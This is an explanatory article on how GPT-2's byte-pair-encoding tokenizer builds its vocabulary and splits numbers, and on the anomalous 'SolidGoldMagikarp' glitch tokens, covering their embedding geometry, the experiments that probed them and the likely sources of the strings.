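# Anomalous tokens and number splitting in the GPT-2 tokenizer

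## How GPT-2 turns text into tokens

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. A token is a string of bytes with its own number, the token ID, in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. The tokenizer is the program that converts between text and token IDs. Most tokens are common words or parts of words, but a few are strange strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", and earlier GPT models responded off topic when users asked about that one. The tokenizer also represents some numbers as single tokens but splits others in two, at places unrelated to arithmetic. Both oddities result from how OpenAI built the vocabulary. They have also affected research on GPT-2's inner workings, because researchers have had to choose test prompts that fit the available tokens.

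### Building the vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Under UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four. A language model could read text one byte at a time, and a vocabulary of 256 tokens would let it represent any text. But in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that byte-level models performed worse than word-level ones, both in earlier work and in their own attempts. Bytes also make for long sequences, and GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens at once. A vocabulary of whole words makes sequences shorter, but it will always lack some of the words people type.

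Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is a compromise between the two. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a method of data compression, and its use in language models keeps the same core. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, set out the training procedure as a loop:

1. Take a sample of text as a sequence of bytes, and treat each byte as a token.
2. Count all pairs of adjacent tokens and pick the most frequent pair.
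3. Create a new token for that pair, give it the next free ID, and substitute it for the pair wherever the pair occurs.
4. Return to step 2, until the vocabulary has the size you want.

Each pass adds one joining rule, a merge. A small example shows the loop at work. Suppose the whole sample consists of nine words, and that merges may not cross from one word into the next:

tea tea sea pea eat she she she he

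The pair "e" + "a" occurs five times, more than any other, so it becomes the first new token. Its ID is 256 because the single bytes already use IDs 0 to 255. Three more passes give the following list.

| Merge | Pair joined | Times it occurs | New token | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 5 | ea | 256 |
| 2 | h + e | 4 | he | 257 |
| 3 | s + he | 3 | she | 258 |
| 4 | t + ea | 2 | tea | 259 |

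The third merge builds on a token that the second one made, and the fourth builds on the first, so the procedure assembles whole words out of pieces. The sample has gone from 26 tokens to 12. A merge never removes the tokens it joins. For example, "he" stays in the vocabulary even though three of its four occurrences are now part of "she". A large vocabulary therefore contains fragments that almost never appear on their own in text, including some of GPT-2's strangest tokens.

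Karpathy and Turgutlu ran 20 merges on a blog post, which reduced it from about 24,000 bytes to about 19,000 tokens. OpenAI ran 50,000 merges for GPT-2. The tokens created by those merges, the 256 single bytes, and an end-of-text token that separates documents make up GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes. Radford and colleagues point out that common implementations of BPE started from Unicode characters instead. To cover every possible string, those implementations would have needed more than 130,000 basic symbols before any merges, while typical vocabularies held 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in total.

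### Encoding new text

Once the list of merges is fixed, the tokenizer can encode words that were never in the sample. It splits a word into bytes, finds the adjacent pair whose merge came earliest in training, and joins that pair wherever it occurs in the word. It repeats this until no adjacent pair is on the list.

The four merges above turn the word "sheath" into five tokens. Two of its adjacent pairs are on the list, "e" + "a" (merge 1) and "h" + "e" (merge 2). BPE applies the earlier merge first, which gives s, h, ea, t, h. The "e" is now part of "ea", so neither "he" nor "she" can form, and no other pair is on the list. Choosing the longest matching vocabulary entry first would have given only four tokens: she, a, t, h. BPE instead applies merges in the order in which training produced them, because later merges depend on the products of earlier ones. A long token can therefore go unused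 in a word that contains it.

From 256 on, GPT-2's token IDs follow the order in which the merges were learned. Sebastian Raschka printed the start of the list in a teaching notebook on BPE: "!" has ID 0, the single bytes run up to 255, and the first merges are " t" at 256 and " a" at 257, each with a leading space. The single bytes are not in numerical order, since "!" is byte 33 and the space, byte 32, has ID 220. The sentence "This is some text" becomes 1212, 318, 617, 2420, so OpenAI's procedure formed " is" before " some" and both before "This". The last merge made token 50255, and the end-of-text marker has the final ID, 50256.

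A low ID thus suggests that a pair was frequent in the tokenizer's sample, and a high ID suggests that it was barely frequent enough to be included. But an ID is only a rough measure of how often a token appears in text. In the toy vocabulary, "he" has a lower ID than "she" but occurs less often after all four merges.

### The pattern that cuts text first

Without restrictions, BPE would also join words to the characters that follow them. Radford and colleagues saw it produce many versions of "dog", such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", which they considered a poor use of limited vocabulary slots. They therefore barred merges between different categories of character. The tokenizer enforces this ban through pre-tokenization. Before applying any merges, it uses a fixed rule to cut the text into chunks, and it then merges only within each chunk. In OpenAI's code, the rule is a regular expression,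 a compact notation for text patterns, with twelve alternatives. The table lists them in order, with the first seven together in one row. The tokenizer moves through the text from left to right and at each point uses the first alternative that matches.

| Part of the pattern | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `'s`, `'t`, `'re`, `'ve`, `'m`, `'ll`, `'d` | seven English endings after an apostrophe |
| optional space, then `\p{L}+` | a run of letters from any script |
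| optional space, then `\p{N}+` | a run of digits or other number characters, of any length |
| optional space, then `[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` | a run of punctuation or symbols |
| `\s+(?!\S)` | a run of whitespace, short of the last character if a word follows |
| `\s+` | any whitespace still left over |

Under this rule, "Hello world123 how are you?" splits into "Hello", " world", "123", " how", " are", " you" and "?". The digits are separated from the letters, and most words keep the space before them. Radford and colleagues made that space the only exception to their ban because it compresses text much better and breaks up few additional words. The whitespace rule exists to keep that space attached to the word. If five spaces come before "you", the first four form their own chunk and the fifth stays with the word, so the model receives the usual " you".

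A word can have different tokens with and without a leading space, as the blogger nostalgebraist showed in *bpe blues*. The token for " Example", with a space, is number 17934, and the token for "Example", without one, is number 16281. The numbers are unrelated, so the model has to learn from its training text that the two tokens mean the same thing. Capitalization adds more versions of each word, and the versions can split differently. Inside a sentence, " farther" is a single token, but without the space it becomes "f", "art" and "her", and at the start of a sentence it becomes " F", "art" and "her". A user who types a prompt normally begins without a space, and so unintentionally picks tokens that appear in the training text mostly at the beginnings of paragraphs.

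The tokenizer's splitting pattern begins with seven English endings, such as "'s", so Nostalgebraist's description of the tokenizer as completely generic, with nothing particular to English, is slightly too strong. The pattern lists these endings only in lower case. Karpathy and Turgutlu show that "how's" therefore splits into "how" and "'s", while the apostrophe in "HOW'S" ends up alone. A curly apostrophe also ends up alone. OpenAI acknowledges the mistake about capitals in a comment in its code.

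The pattern matches numbers with `\p{N}+`. The plus sign sets no upper limit, so a run of digits of any length is one chunk (OpenAI's later tokenizers do set a limit). The merges then determine how that chunk is split into tokens, so whether a number stays whole depends on how often its digits appeared side by side in the tokenizer's training sample. In Karpathy and Turgutlu's example, 127 is one token and 677 is two.

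The published pattern would allow runs of spaces to merge, and such runs are common in program code. But when Karpathy and Turgutlu encoded a short Python program, each space in the indentation was encoded separately as token 220. They infer that OpenAI applied some further rule when training the tokenizer. OpenAI has released the code that applies the merges, but not the code that learned them.

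### Two training runs, two bodies of text

OpenAI fitted the tokenizer, froze it, and then trained GPT-2 on text that the tokenizer had already turned into IDs. The two stages can use different text, sometimes deliberately. Karpathy and Turgutlu mention that a tokenizer's sample may contain extra text in other languages so that those languages get more merges and shorter sequences. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, add that the tokenizer's sample is typically smaller than the model's training data and, ideally, representative of it.

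Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's score for approval by other users). They removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, which left about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. In their section on the tokenizer, they don't specify which text they used to learn the merges.

The tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed before the model's training begins. If a string was common in the tokenizer's sample, it has a token, and the model has an embedding for that token even if the string never appears in the model's training data.

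### What the model learns about a token

GPT-2 has an embedding matrix with one row for each of its 50,257 tokens. In the smallest version of the model, each row is a vector of 768 numbers, so the matrix contains about 38.6 million numbers, close to a third of the model's parameters. The model looks up the row for each input token and works with that vector from then on, without using the token's spelling.

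At the other end, the model has computed a final vector, h, and has to turn it into a prediction. For this it uses a second matrix of the same shape, the unembedding. The score of token i, its logit, is the product of h with that token's row:

zᵢ = uᵢ · h

A function called softmax then converts the 50,257 logits into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training adjusts both matrices using a gradient, which measures how a small change to each number would affect the error. If a token is absent from the current batch of training text, its row in the embedding isn't used in the computation, so the row's gradient is zero. Land and Bartolo note that only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can still change such a row. If a token never appears in training, its row therefore keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it toward zero.

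The unembedding behaves differently because the softmax involves every token at every prediction. With the usual training error, −log p of the correct token, the gradient for row uᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where h is the model's output vector and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. An absent token is never correct, so each prediction moves its row slightly in the direction of −h, in proportion to the probability the model assigned it. Early in training that probability is about 1 in 50,000 for every token, so the rows of all absent tokens move in nearly the same way. Land and Bartolo describe the result as a shared movement away from the model's average output vector, and they use it to find under-trained tokens, which rarely appeared in training.

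GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to predict the next token, whereas many models use two separate matrices. Each row of the matrix receives gradients from both uses. If a token never occurs in the training data, training still updates its row, but only to make the model less likely to predict that token. If a user later types the token, the model receives an input vector that was never trained to serve as input.

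### Circuits, patching and the choice of GPT-2 small

Between the two ends, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer, a small network that processes each position separately. A circuit is a small set of these heads and MLP layers, with their connections, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. To find one, researchers often use patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Louvre is in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. Then they repeat one run with one component's activity replaced by its activity from the other run, and see how far the answer shifts. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". It equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities,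 so the logits of the other 50,255 tokens don't affect it.

Comparing logits and patching both depend on how the tokenizer splits text. Each logit corresponds to one token, so an answer that takes two tokens has no single logit to compare. Patching is simplest when the two prompts have the same number of tokens, because each position in one then has a counterpart in the other. Many circuit studies therefore adopt a single-token constraint, which requires every name, number or answer in the test dataset to be exactly one token.

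These studies very often use GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four models that Radford and colleagues trained. They list it as having 12 layers and 117 million parameters, compared with 48 layers and 1,542 million parameters for the largest. OpenAI published its weights, it runs on ordinary hardware, and researchers can patch every head and MLP layer in turn within a reasonable time, yet it writes grammatical English and handles simple tasks. Researchers can also compare their findings with the circuits already published for it. They must also use its vocabulary, because the weights work only with the token IDs used in training.

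## The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens and how models responded to them

Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that some GPT models could not repeat certain tokens from their vocabulary. They discovered this by accident while working on a method for finding prompts that lead a model to a chosen word. The method gradually adjusts a prompt's embeddings until the word becomes likely. It depends on how tokens are arranged in embedding space, so they studied that arrangement with k-means clustering.

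K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each point to the group with the nearest centroid (the average of the group's members), recomputes the centroids, and repeats. Many of the resulting groups contained tokens with related meanings. To check a group, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centroid. They kept getting the same few tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which usually belonged to a different group.

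They found that many of these tokens lay nearest to the centroid of all 50,257 tokens, not nearest to the origin as they had first guessed. Web searches for the strings turned up little, so they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp". It repeated the string as "distribute".

A few people knew about this token at least three days before the first post. In a Twitter thread from 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user named it as a favourite. Another reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, reliably answered "distribute", while the earlier text-davinci-002 answered "disperse".

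### Testing the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested every token by asking davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to repeat it. GPT-3 is the much larger successor to GPT-2 and has the same vocabulary. A pattern-matching program compared the answers with the tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters and quotation marks, and ruled out all but a few thousand. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens.

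They sorted the 374 tokens into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused tokens are often word fragments left over from BPE's merges. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". It could produce such a fragment inside the full word, but rarely by itself.

The count of 374 depends on the procedure. A token had to fail with both models to stay on the list, and copying a list of 50 strange strings is probably harder than copying one. The boundary between the two groups is also imprecise. Rumbelow and Watkins call their working definition of "truly weird" fuzzy, and they later extended the published list to 141 tokens. Two of these, " Leilan" and "aterasu", are also on the list of merely confused tokens. Another 24 of the 141 are control characters, single bytes that seldom occur in ordinary text.

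### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT produced

Most of the strange answers came from davinci-instruct-beta. The table gives one example of each of several kinds.

| Kind of answer | Token in the request | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| A different word | " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" |
| Another token from the list | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
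| Unrelated spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Refusal of access | several | "You are not authorized to access this information." |

Some words recurred across completions. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) estimate in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a token the models could repeat normally. They found no sign of this pattern in GPT-2 or GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI that uses GPT-2's vocabulary.

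ChatGPT's answers were less varied. For most of the weird tokens it stopped after the opening quotation mark. For a few it gave a fixed substitute, such as "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and " reception" for " guiActiveUn".

A reader's experiment in the comments on the second post helps explain the word "distribute". The reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each glitch token (a token that makes a model behave abnormally). For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the answers began with "disperse", "allocate" and "circulate". The model therefore seems to have treated the token's input vector much like that of "distribute", and not only when asked to repeat the token. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, the answers included "blockchain" and "mining". The model had no access to the token's spelling, so it must have learned this connection from text containing the token. At least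 one token on the list therefore received some useful training.

The prompts account for part of the more ominous output. In the same comments, a reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described the list as a coded language that something had invented, and asked for a sentence about the inventor. GPT-3 described a powerful being that distributes its own code across the universe. Without the tokens, the same prompt still produced a sentence about a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential.

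ChatGPT's behaviour also changed during the study. When Rumbelow and Watkins first asked ChatGPT to repeat " Smartstocks", it answered "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and by publication it stopped after the opening quotation mark. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though davinci-instruct still behaved strangely. They gave no cause. Later tests of ChatGPT therefore can't check the early results, but anyone can still run GPT-2 and GPT-J with the same weights.

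### Different answers at temperature 0

When a model generates text, a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0, the software takes that token, and the same prompt should produce the same text.

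With many of the weird tokens, GPT-3 gave varying answers even at temperature 0. The request to repeat "StreamerBot" produced the insult in the table on one attempt, but other attempts often produced a claim not to understand. The responses "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." appeared about equally often for " guiActiveUn". Other tokens gave consistent results. All twelve wordings of the request to repeat " Dragonbound" produced "Deity".

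Rumbelow and Watkins guess that floating-point error is the cause. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If a server orders its work differently from one request to the next, the logits can shift slightly. This changes the model's top choice only when the two highest logits are almost equal. An unfamiliar token might leave the model with many nearly equal options, in which case rounding would affect which one it picks.

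The two answers for " guiActiveUn" fit this account. Both begin with "You are" and first differ at the next token, " not" or " a", which determines the rest of the answer. Nearly tied scores for those two tokens would produce such an even split. But Rumbelow and Watkins did not report the scores, so the explanation remains a guess. People at OpenAI or close to it had told them only that such errors were known and rare.

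### Repetition in GPT-2 and GPT-J

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins returned to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL (the largest version) and GPT-J. They first tried the same direct requests. The models almost never repeated the tokens, but this is weak evidence because they had not been trained to follow instructions. Their replies were mostly blander than GPT-3's, although GPT-2 XL occasionally produced statements about being the most powerful in the world. Rumbelow and Watkins did not report what the same requests produced with ordinary tokens.

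A fairer test gave each model three examples of copying, followed by the token to copy:

```
'Turntable' > 'Turntable'
' expectation' > ' expectation'
'215' > '215'
'EStreamFrame' >
```

A model that only predicts text can continue this pattern even if it can't follow instructions. Rumbelow and Watkins ran the test with 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

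| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

This is the clearest evidence that GPT-2 itself has trouble with these tokens. The nonsense strings matter most here because they are unfamiliar too, but the tokenizer can usually split them into short, familiar tokens that a model can copy one by one. An anomalous string reaches the model as one unfamiliar token. The trouble therefore comes from the token, not just from the oddness of the string.

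GPT-2 XL still copied half of the anomalous tokens, and even GPT-2 small copied a fifth. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-J has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but did much worse.

### Distances from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins also measured each token embedding's distance from the centroid of the whole vocabulary. Scales differ between models, so a distance is meaningful only when compared with the average for the same model.

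| Model | Nearest token | Average token | Farthest token | Position of many anomalous tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 5.57 | near the centroid |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.10 | 1.84 | 3.34 | far from the centroid |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.31 | near the centroid |

In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies only 0.063 from the centroid, about a sixteenth of the average distance. *Mapping the semantic void* describes GPT-J's embeddings as occupying the region where two spherical shells overlap, so the anomalous tokens sit in an otherwise nearly empty middle. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest to the centroid are common ones such as "'re" and " It", while "rawdownload" is the farthest.

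The pattern has exceptions in GPT-2 small. The 20 tokens farthest from its centroid include "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable", all of which are on the list of 141 weird tokens. Distance from the centroid therefore can't define a glitch token, even within one model.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that tokens near the centroid might be harder to repeat. The results are consistent with this, since GPT-2 XL did best and its anomalous tokens are far from the centroid. But the three models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of distance. A better test would compare near and far anomalous tokens within one model.

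#### Hubness

The anomalous tokens also appeared among the nearest neighbours of almost every token that Rumbelow and Watkins looked up. A commenter identified this as hubness, a known effect in spaces with many dimensions, where a few points become close neighbours of a very large number of others. Points near the centroid are the natural candidates. If c is the centroid of N points y₁, …, y_N, the average squared distance from a point x to all of them is

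(1/N) Σⱼ ‖x − yⱼ‖² = ‖x − c‖² + (1/N) Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − c‖²

The last term is the same for every x, so the token nearest to the centroid has the smallest average squared distance to the whole vocabulary.

This also explains how k-means revealed the tokens. Suppose that the ordinary tokens in a group each lie 1.0 from the overall centroid, and that the group's own centroid lies 0.5 from it. By the same formula, the mean squared distance of the members from their own centroid is 1.0² − 0.5² = 0.75, so a typical member is about 0.87 away. A token at the overall centroid is only 0.5 from the group's centroid, so it can be the nearest token to the centroids of many groups, although k-means assigns it to just one.

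Hubness explains how these tokens were discovered, but not why they lie near the centroid or why models fail to repeat them. It also can't explain the failures in GPT-2 XL, where the anomalous tokens tend to lie far from the centroid.

### Little training and tied embeddings

Rumbelow and Watkins mainly suggested that these tokens had rarely or never appeared in the models' training text. Many of them look like Reddit usernames, game logs or code from online shops, which OpenAI may have left out of it.

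Token counts support this for GPT-2. *Glitch Token Catalog - (Almost) a Full Clear* counts GPT-2's tokens in 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The rarest tokens overlap heavily with the known glitch tokens. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI's data was somewhat different, and it doesn't establish what was in GPT-3's training data.

The embeddings also suggest that some tokens were absent from the training data. In GPT-2 small, the 21 tokens nearest to the centroid are all between 1.530 and 1.537 from it, and many are control characters or strings from the list of weird tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the 20 farthest tokens are between 3.32 and 3.34 from the centroid. Such narrow ranges would be expected if training had moved the rows of absent tokens together, as the gradient for the unembedding implies. They don't prove that it did, because points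 equally far from a centre can still be far from one another.

In GPT-J, the anomalous tokens' embeddings nearly coincide, because two tokens that each lie about 0.063 from the centroid can be at most about 0.13 apart. GPT-J's input and output embeddings aren't tied, so if these tokens never occurred in training, only their starting values and weight decay can account for their positions.

Tied embeddings could also affect repetition. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post pointed out that GPT-J, unlike the two GPT-2 models, has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and expected this to make it harder for GPT-J to copy rare tokens. A model with tied embeddings may be able to copy a token by passing its input vector through to the output. If the matrices are separate, the model must learn to map the input vector to a different output vector, which it can't do for a token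 that never appears in training.

The results support this only weakly. GPT-J had the largest drop, copying 100% of ordinary words but 20% of anomalous tokens, but GPT-2 small copied almost the same share of anomalous tokens. Tying can't cause the failures, since they also occur without it. It also doesn't explain why the anomalous tokens are near the centroid in GPT-2 small and far from it in GPT-2 XL, because both models have tied embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the two models may have started training from different initial values. Nobody can check this from the final weights without OpenAI's training records.

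### The interior-point argument

Another explanation concerns only the model's output. It starts from the logit formula, zᵢ = uᵢ · h. Suppose that the unembedding row of token t is a weighted average of the rows of other tokens:

uₜ = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aⱼ = 1

Multiplying both sides by h gives

zₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ(uⱼ · h) = Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ ≤ maxⱼ zⱼ

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so for any h the model computes, some other token scores at least as high as t. At temperature 0, t can appear only if it ties for the highest score. At higher temperatures it can appear by chance, but its probability is at most one half.

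In geometric terms, uₜ lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this limit for language models three years before the discovery of the glitch tokens. It depends on the absence of a bias, a fixed number that some models add to each token's logit. With biases bⱼ, the equation becomes

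zₜ = Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ + (bₜ − Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ)

A large enough bias bₜ can make the token rank first. GPT-2 has no such bias, so the argument would apply to any of its tokens that lay inside the hull.

The limit seems to fit tokens that lie near the centre. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* used random vectors in place of h and recorded which tokens came first. In this test, 510 tokens never came first, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 more of the 133 weird tokens. In a control run with 50,257 random embeddings, every one came first at least 16 times. The post presents this as some evidence for interior points, but it doesn't explain the other 48 weird tokens.

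But random vectors can miss a token that wins only in a narrow range of directions. Suppose three tokens in two dimensions have the rows (−10, 0), (10, 0) and (0, −1). The third row is the nearest to the centroid, yet it is a corner of the triangle the rows form. When h points straight down, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the third token wins. It wins only when h is within about 6 degrees of that direction, or about 3% of all directions. With 768 dimensions, a winning region can easily be too small for random sampling to find.

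Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, had already replaced random sampling with a directed search. For each token, their program starts with h equal to the token's own row. If another token scores higher, the program reflects h across the boundary where the two scores are equal and tries again. If it finds no winning vector within 2,500 steps, an exact calculation determines whether one exists.

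For GPT-2 small, the search found a winning vector for every token, so the exact calculation wasn't needed. The interior-point argument therefore doesn't apply to any of its tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". The same method did find tokens without a winning vector in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare or noisy fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no such tokens in two more transformer language models.

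This agrees with a trend that Demeter and colleagues saw in smaller models. For one type of model, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities averaged 0.4% with 50 dimensions and 40% with 200. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which makes it much easier for every token to extend farther than the others in some direction.

The test did not include GPT-2 XL, but the distances show that "rawdownload", its farthest token from the centroid, can come first. The farthest point from a centroid is always a corner of the hull. If h points from the centroid toward the row for "rawdownload", no other row extends as far in that direction, so the token scores highest. For GPT-J, the published distances are for the input embeddings and don't show where the separate output rows lie.

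Even if some vector would give a token the highest score, the model may never compute that vector. Grivas and colleagues searched all vectors with coordinates between −100 and 100, without checking whether GPT-2's layers could produce them, and they expect some tokens to be hard to reach in practice. That difficulty would be a weaker explanation for the failed repetitions, and an incomplete one. A model can write the same string with other tokens, such as "Space" followed by "Engineers" or smaller pieces, and a limit on one output token doesn't explain why GPT-3 produced insults or a word like "distribute" instead.

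## Where the strange tokens came from

BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it, so one website or log file can put a string into the vocabulary by repeating it thousands of times. Many of GPT-2's strange tokens probably arose this way. OpenAI has released neither the text used to train the tokenizer nor GPT-2's training data, so researchers have had to infer the tokens' origins from the strings themselves.

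Rumbelow and Watkins collected web searches and readers' tips in their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023). *Glitch Token Catalog* and its companion post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, instead searched OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and prompted GPT-2 with a token on its own to see how the model continued.

### Usernames

Members of the Reddit forum r/counting count upwards together, one number per comment. The forum's leaderboard, the "Hall of Counters", includes SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks, Adinida and davidjl123, and GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for each of them. The token for davidjl123 is only " davidjl", because pre-tokenization separates letters from numbers and so no merge could add the "123". The programmer Simon Willison notes that davidjl123 led the forum's old ranking with 163,477 posts, though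 he says only that the token "might" refer to this user. The ID of " davidjl" is 23282, well below the 42090 of " TheNitromeFan", as one would expect for a name that occurred more often.

The tokens are clearly linked to r/counting, since six such unusual names would hardly appear on one leaderboard by coincidence. It is less clear which pages OpenAI collected. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* suggests the leaderboard was the source, but the names also appear beside every comment their owners posted.

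*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* also cites neighbouring IDs as evidence. The tokens "411" (42224), " 412" (42215) and " fundamentalist" (42277) are near "GoldMagikarp" (42202), and the post takes them as signs of counting threads and political discussion on Reddit. This evidence is weak because neighbouring IDs mean that two pairs had similar counts when BPE merged them, and unrelated strings can easily have similar counts.

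The token " TPPStreamerBot" has the most direct attribution, because the bot's creator came forward. Twitch Plays Pokémon was a live stream in which viewers jointly controlled a Pokémon game by typing commands in a chat. Whenever the stream's owner wrote in the chat, the bot copied the message to a live feed on Reddit. The Reddit user SolidGoldMagikarp belonged to the same community.

The tokens " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" almost certainly refer to the Bitcoin developers Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell, who use these names online. Nobody has established why the names were frequent enough to become tokens.

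### Game files and online shops

Many other tokens come from text that software generates. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* attributes ten to Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets. Three of them, "srfN", "istg" and "sqor", appear together in a saved game on GitHub. The post traces "ForgeModLoader", "MpServer" and "UCHIJ" to logs from modified versions of Minecraft, and "PsyNetMessage" to logs from Rocket League.

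Another group comes from online shops. The HTML for what looks like a dress on sale contains "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShipAvailable", "channelAvailability", "inventoryQuantity" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". A broken page on another shopping site contains "soType" and "soDeliveryDate". So many matches on one page make it fairly certain that the tokens came from this type of site, but they don't show which shops were in the tokenizer's sample.

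Attributions based on a single search result are less reliable. The search of OpenWebText changed several of them:

| Token | Earlier suggestion | Evidence in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| "@#&" | censored swearing | 24 files with one to four instances of censored swearing each, and one file with 3,299 instances in code for a Minecraft mod |
| "cffff" | no clear source | 156 files, often logs from World of Warcraft, where it sets the colour of text |
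| "EngineDebug" | a cheat for the game Extreme Paintbrawl 4 | 3 files, including an error log from the game RimWorld |
| "ーン" | an anime character's name | 635 files, often in Japanese spellings of English words such as "blockchain" |

The entry for "@#&" shows the effect of repetition. Nearly all of its occurrences come from one program, although almost every file that contains it supports the obvious explanation.

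*SolidGoldMagikarp III* suggested that "natureconservancy" came from the Canadian branch of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, because the branch's web address contains that string. It found no source for "assetsadobe". The two tokens have IDs within three of each other, and GPT-2 almost always continues "assetsadobe" with the address of a photograph on the American charity's site, nature.org. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* concludes that both tokens came from that site. The neighbouring IDs are stronger evidence here because the model's continuation independently supports the same source.

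The origin of "?????-?????-" is still unknown. It never appears in OpenWebText, and the shorter "?????-" appears in three files, apparently where web pages failed to display embedded tweets. One of those tweets was in Hindi, so the question marks may have replaced characters that some program couldn't represent.

### Japanese game terms

Most of the Japanese tokens, and several in Latin letters, relate to the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. " Leilan" is a character in it, " Mechdragon" and " Skydragon" are series of dragons, and "龍喚士" (dragon caller) appears often on the game's Japanese website. "uyomi" and "aterasu" are the ends of the names Tsukuyomi and Amaterasu, Japanese deities who appear as characters in the game.

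The token "サーティワン", meaning "thirty-one", also comes from the game, though it at first seemed unrelated. A reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp III* explained that the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, once sponsored a dungeon in the Japanese version. Seven entities in that dungeon had names beginning with this word.

The attribution is strong for the group because so many of the terms belong to this one game, but it is weaker for common words and fragments. "ゼウス" is the ordinary Japanese spelling of Zeus, who is also a character in the game. "ーン" occurs in many Japanese words, and the only evidence linking it to the group is that GPT-2 tends to continue it with material from the game.

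### The repeated "ÃÂ" tokens

GPT-2 also has tokens made of "ÃÂ" repeated many times. These characters typically appear when software misreads UTF-8 text as an older encoding with one byte per character and then saves the result. Each time this happens again, every garbled character turns into two, so the string can grow very long.

BPE then builds tokens by doubling. Once "ÃÂ" is a token, the most frequent pair in a long run of it is "ÃÂ" next to "ÃÂ". Merging them creates a token twice as long. Its neighbours are mostly copies of itself, so they merge too. The vocabulary contains a series of such tokens, each twice as long as the one before.

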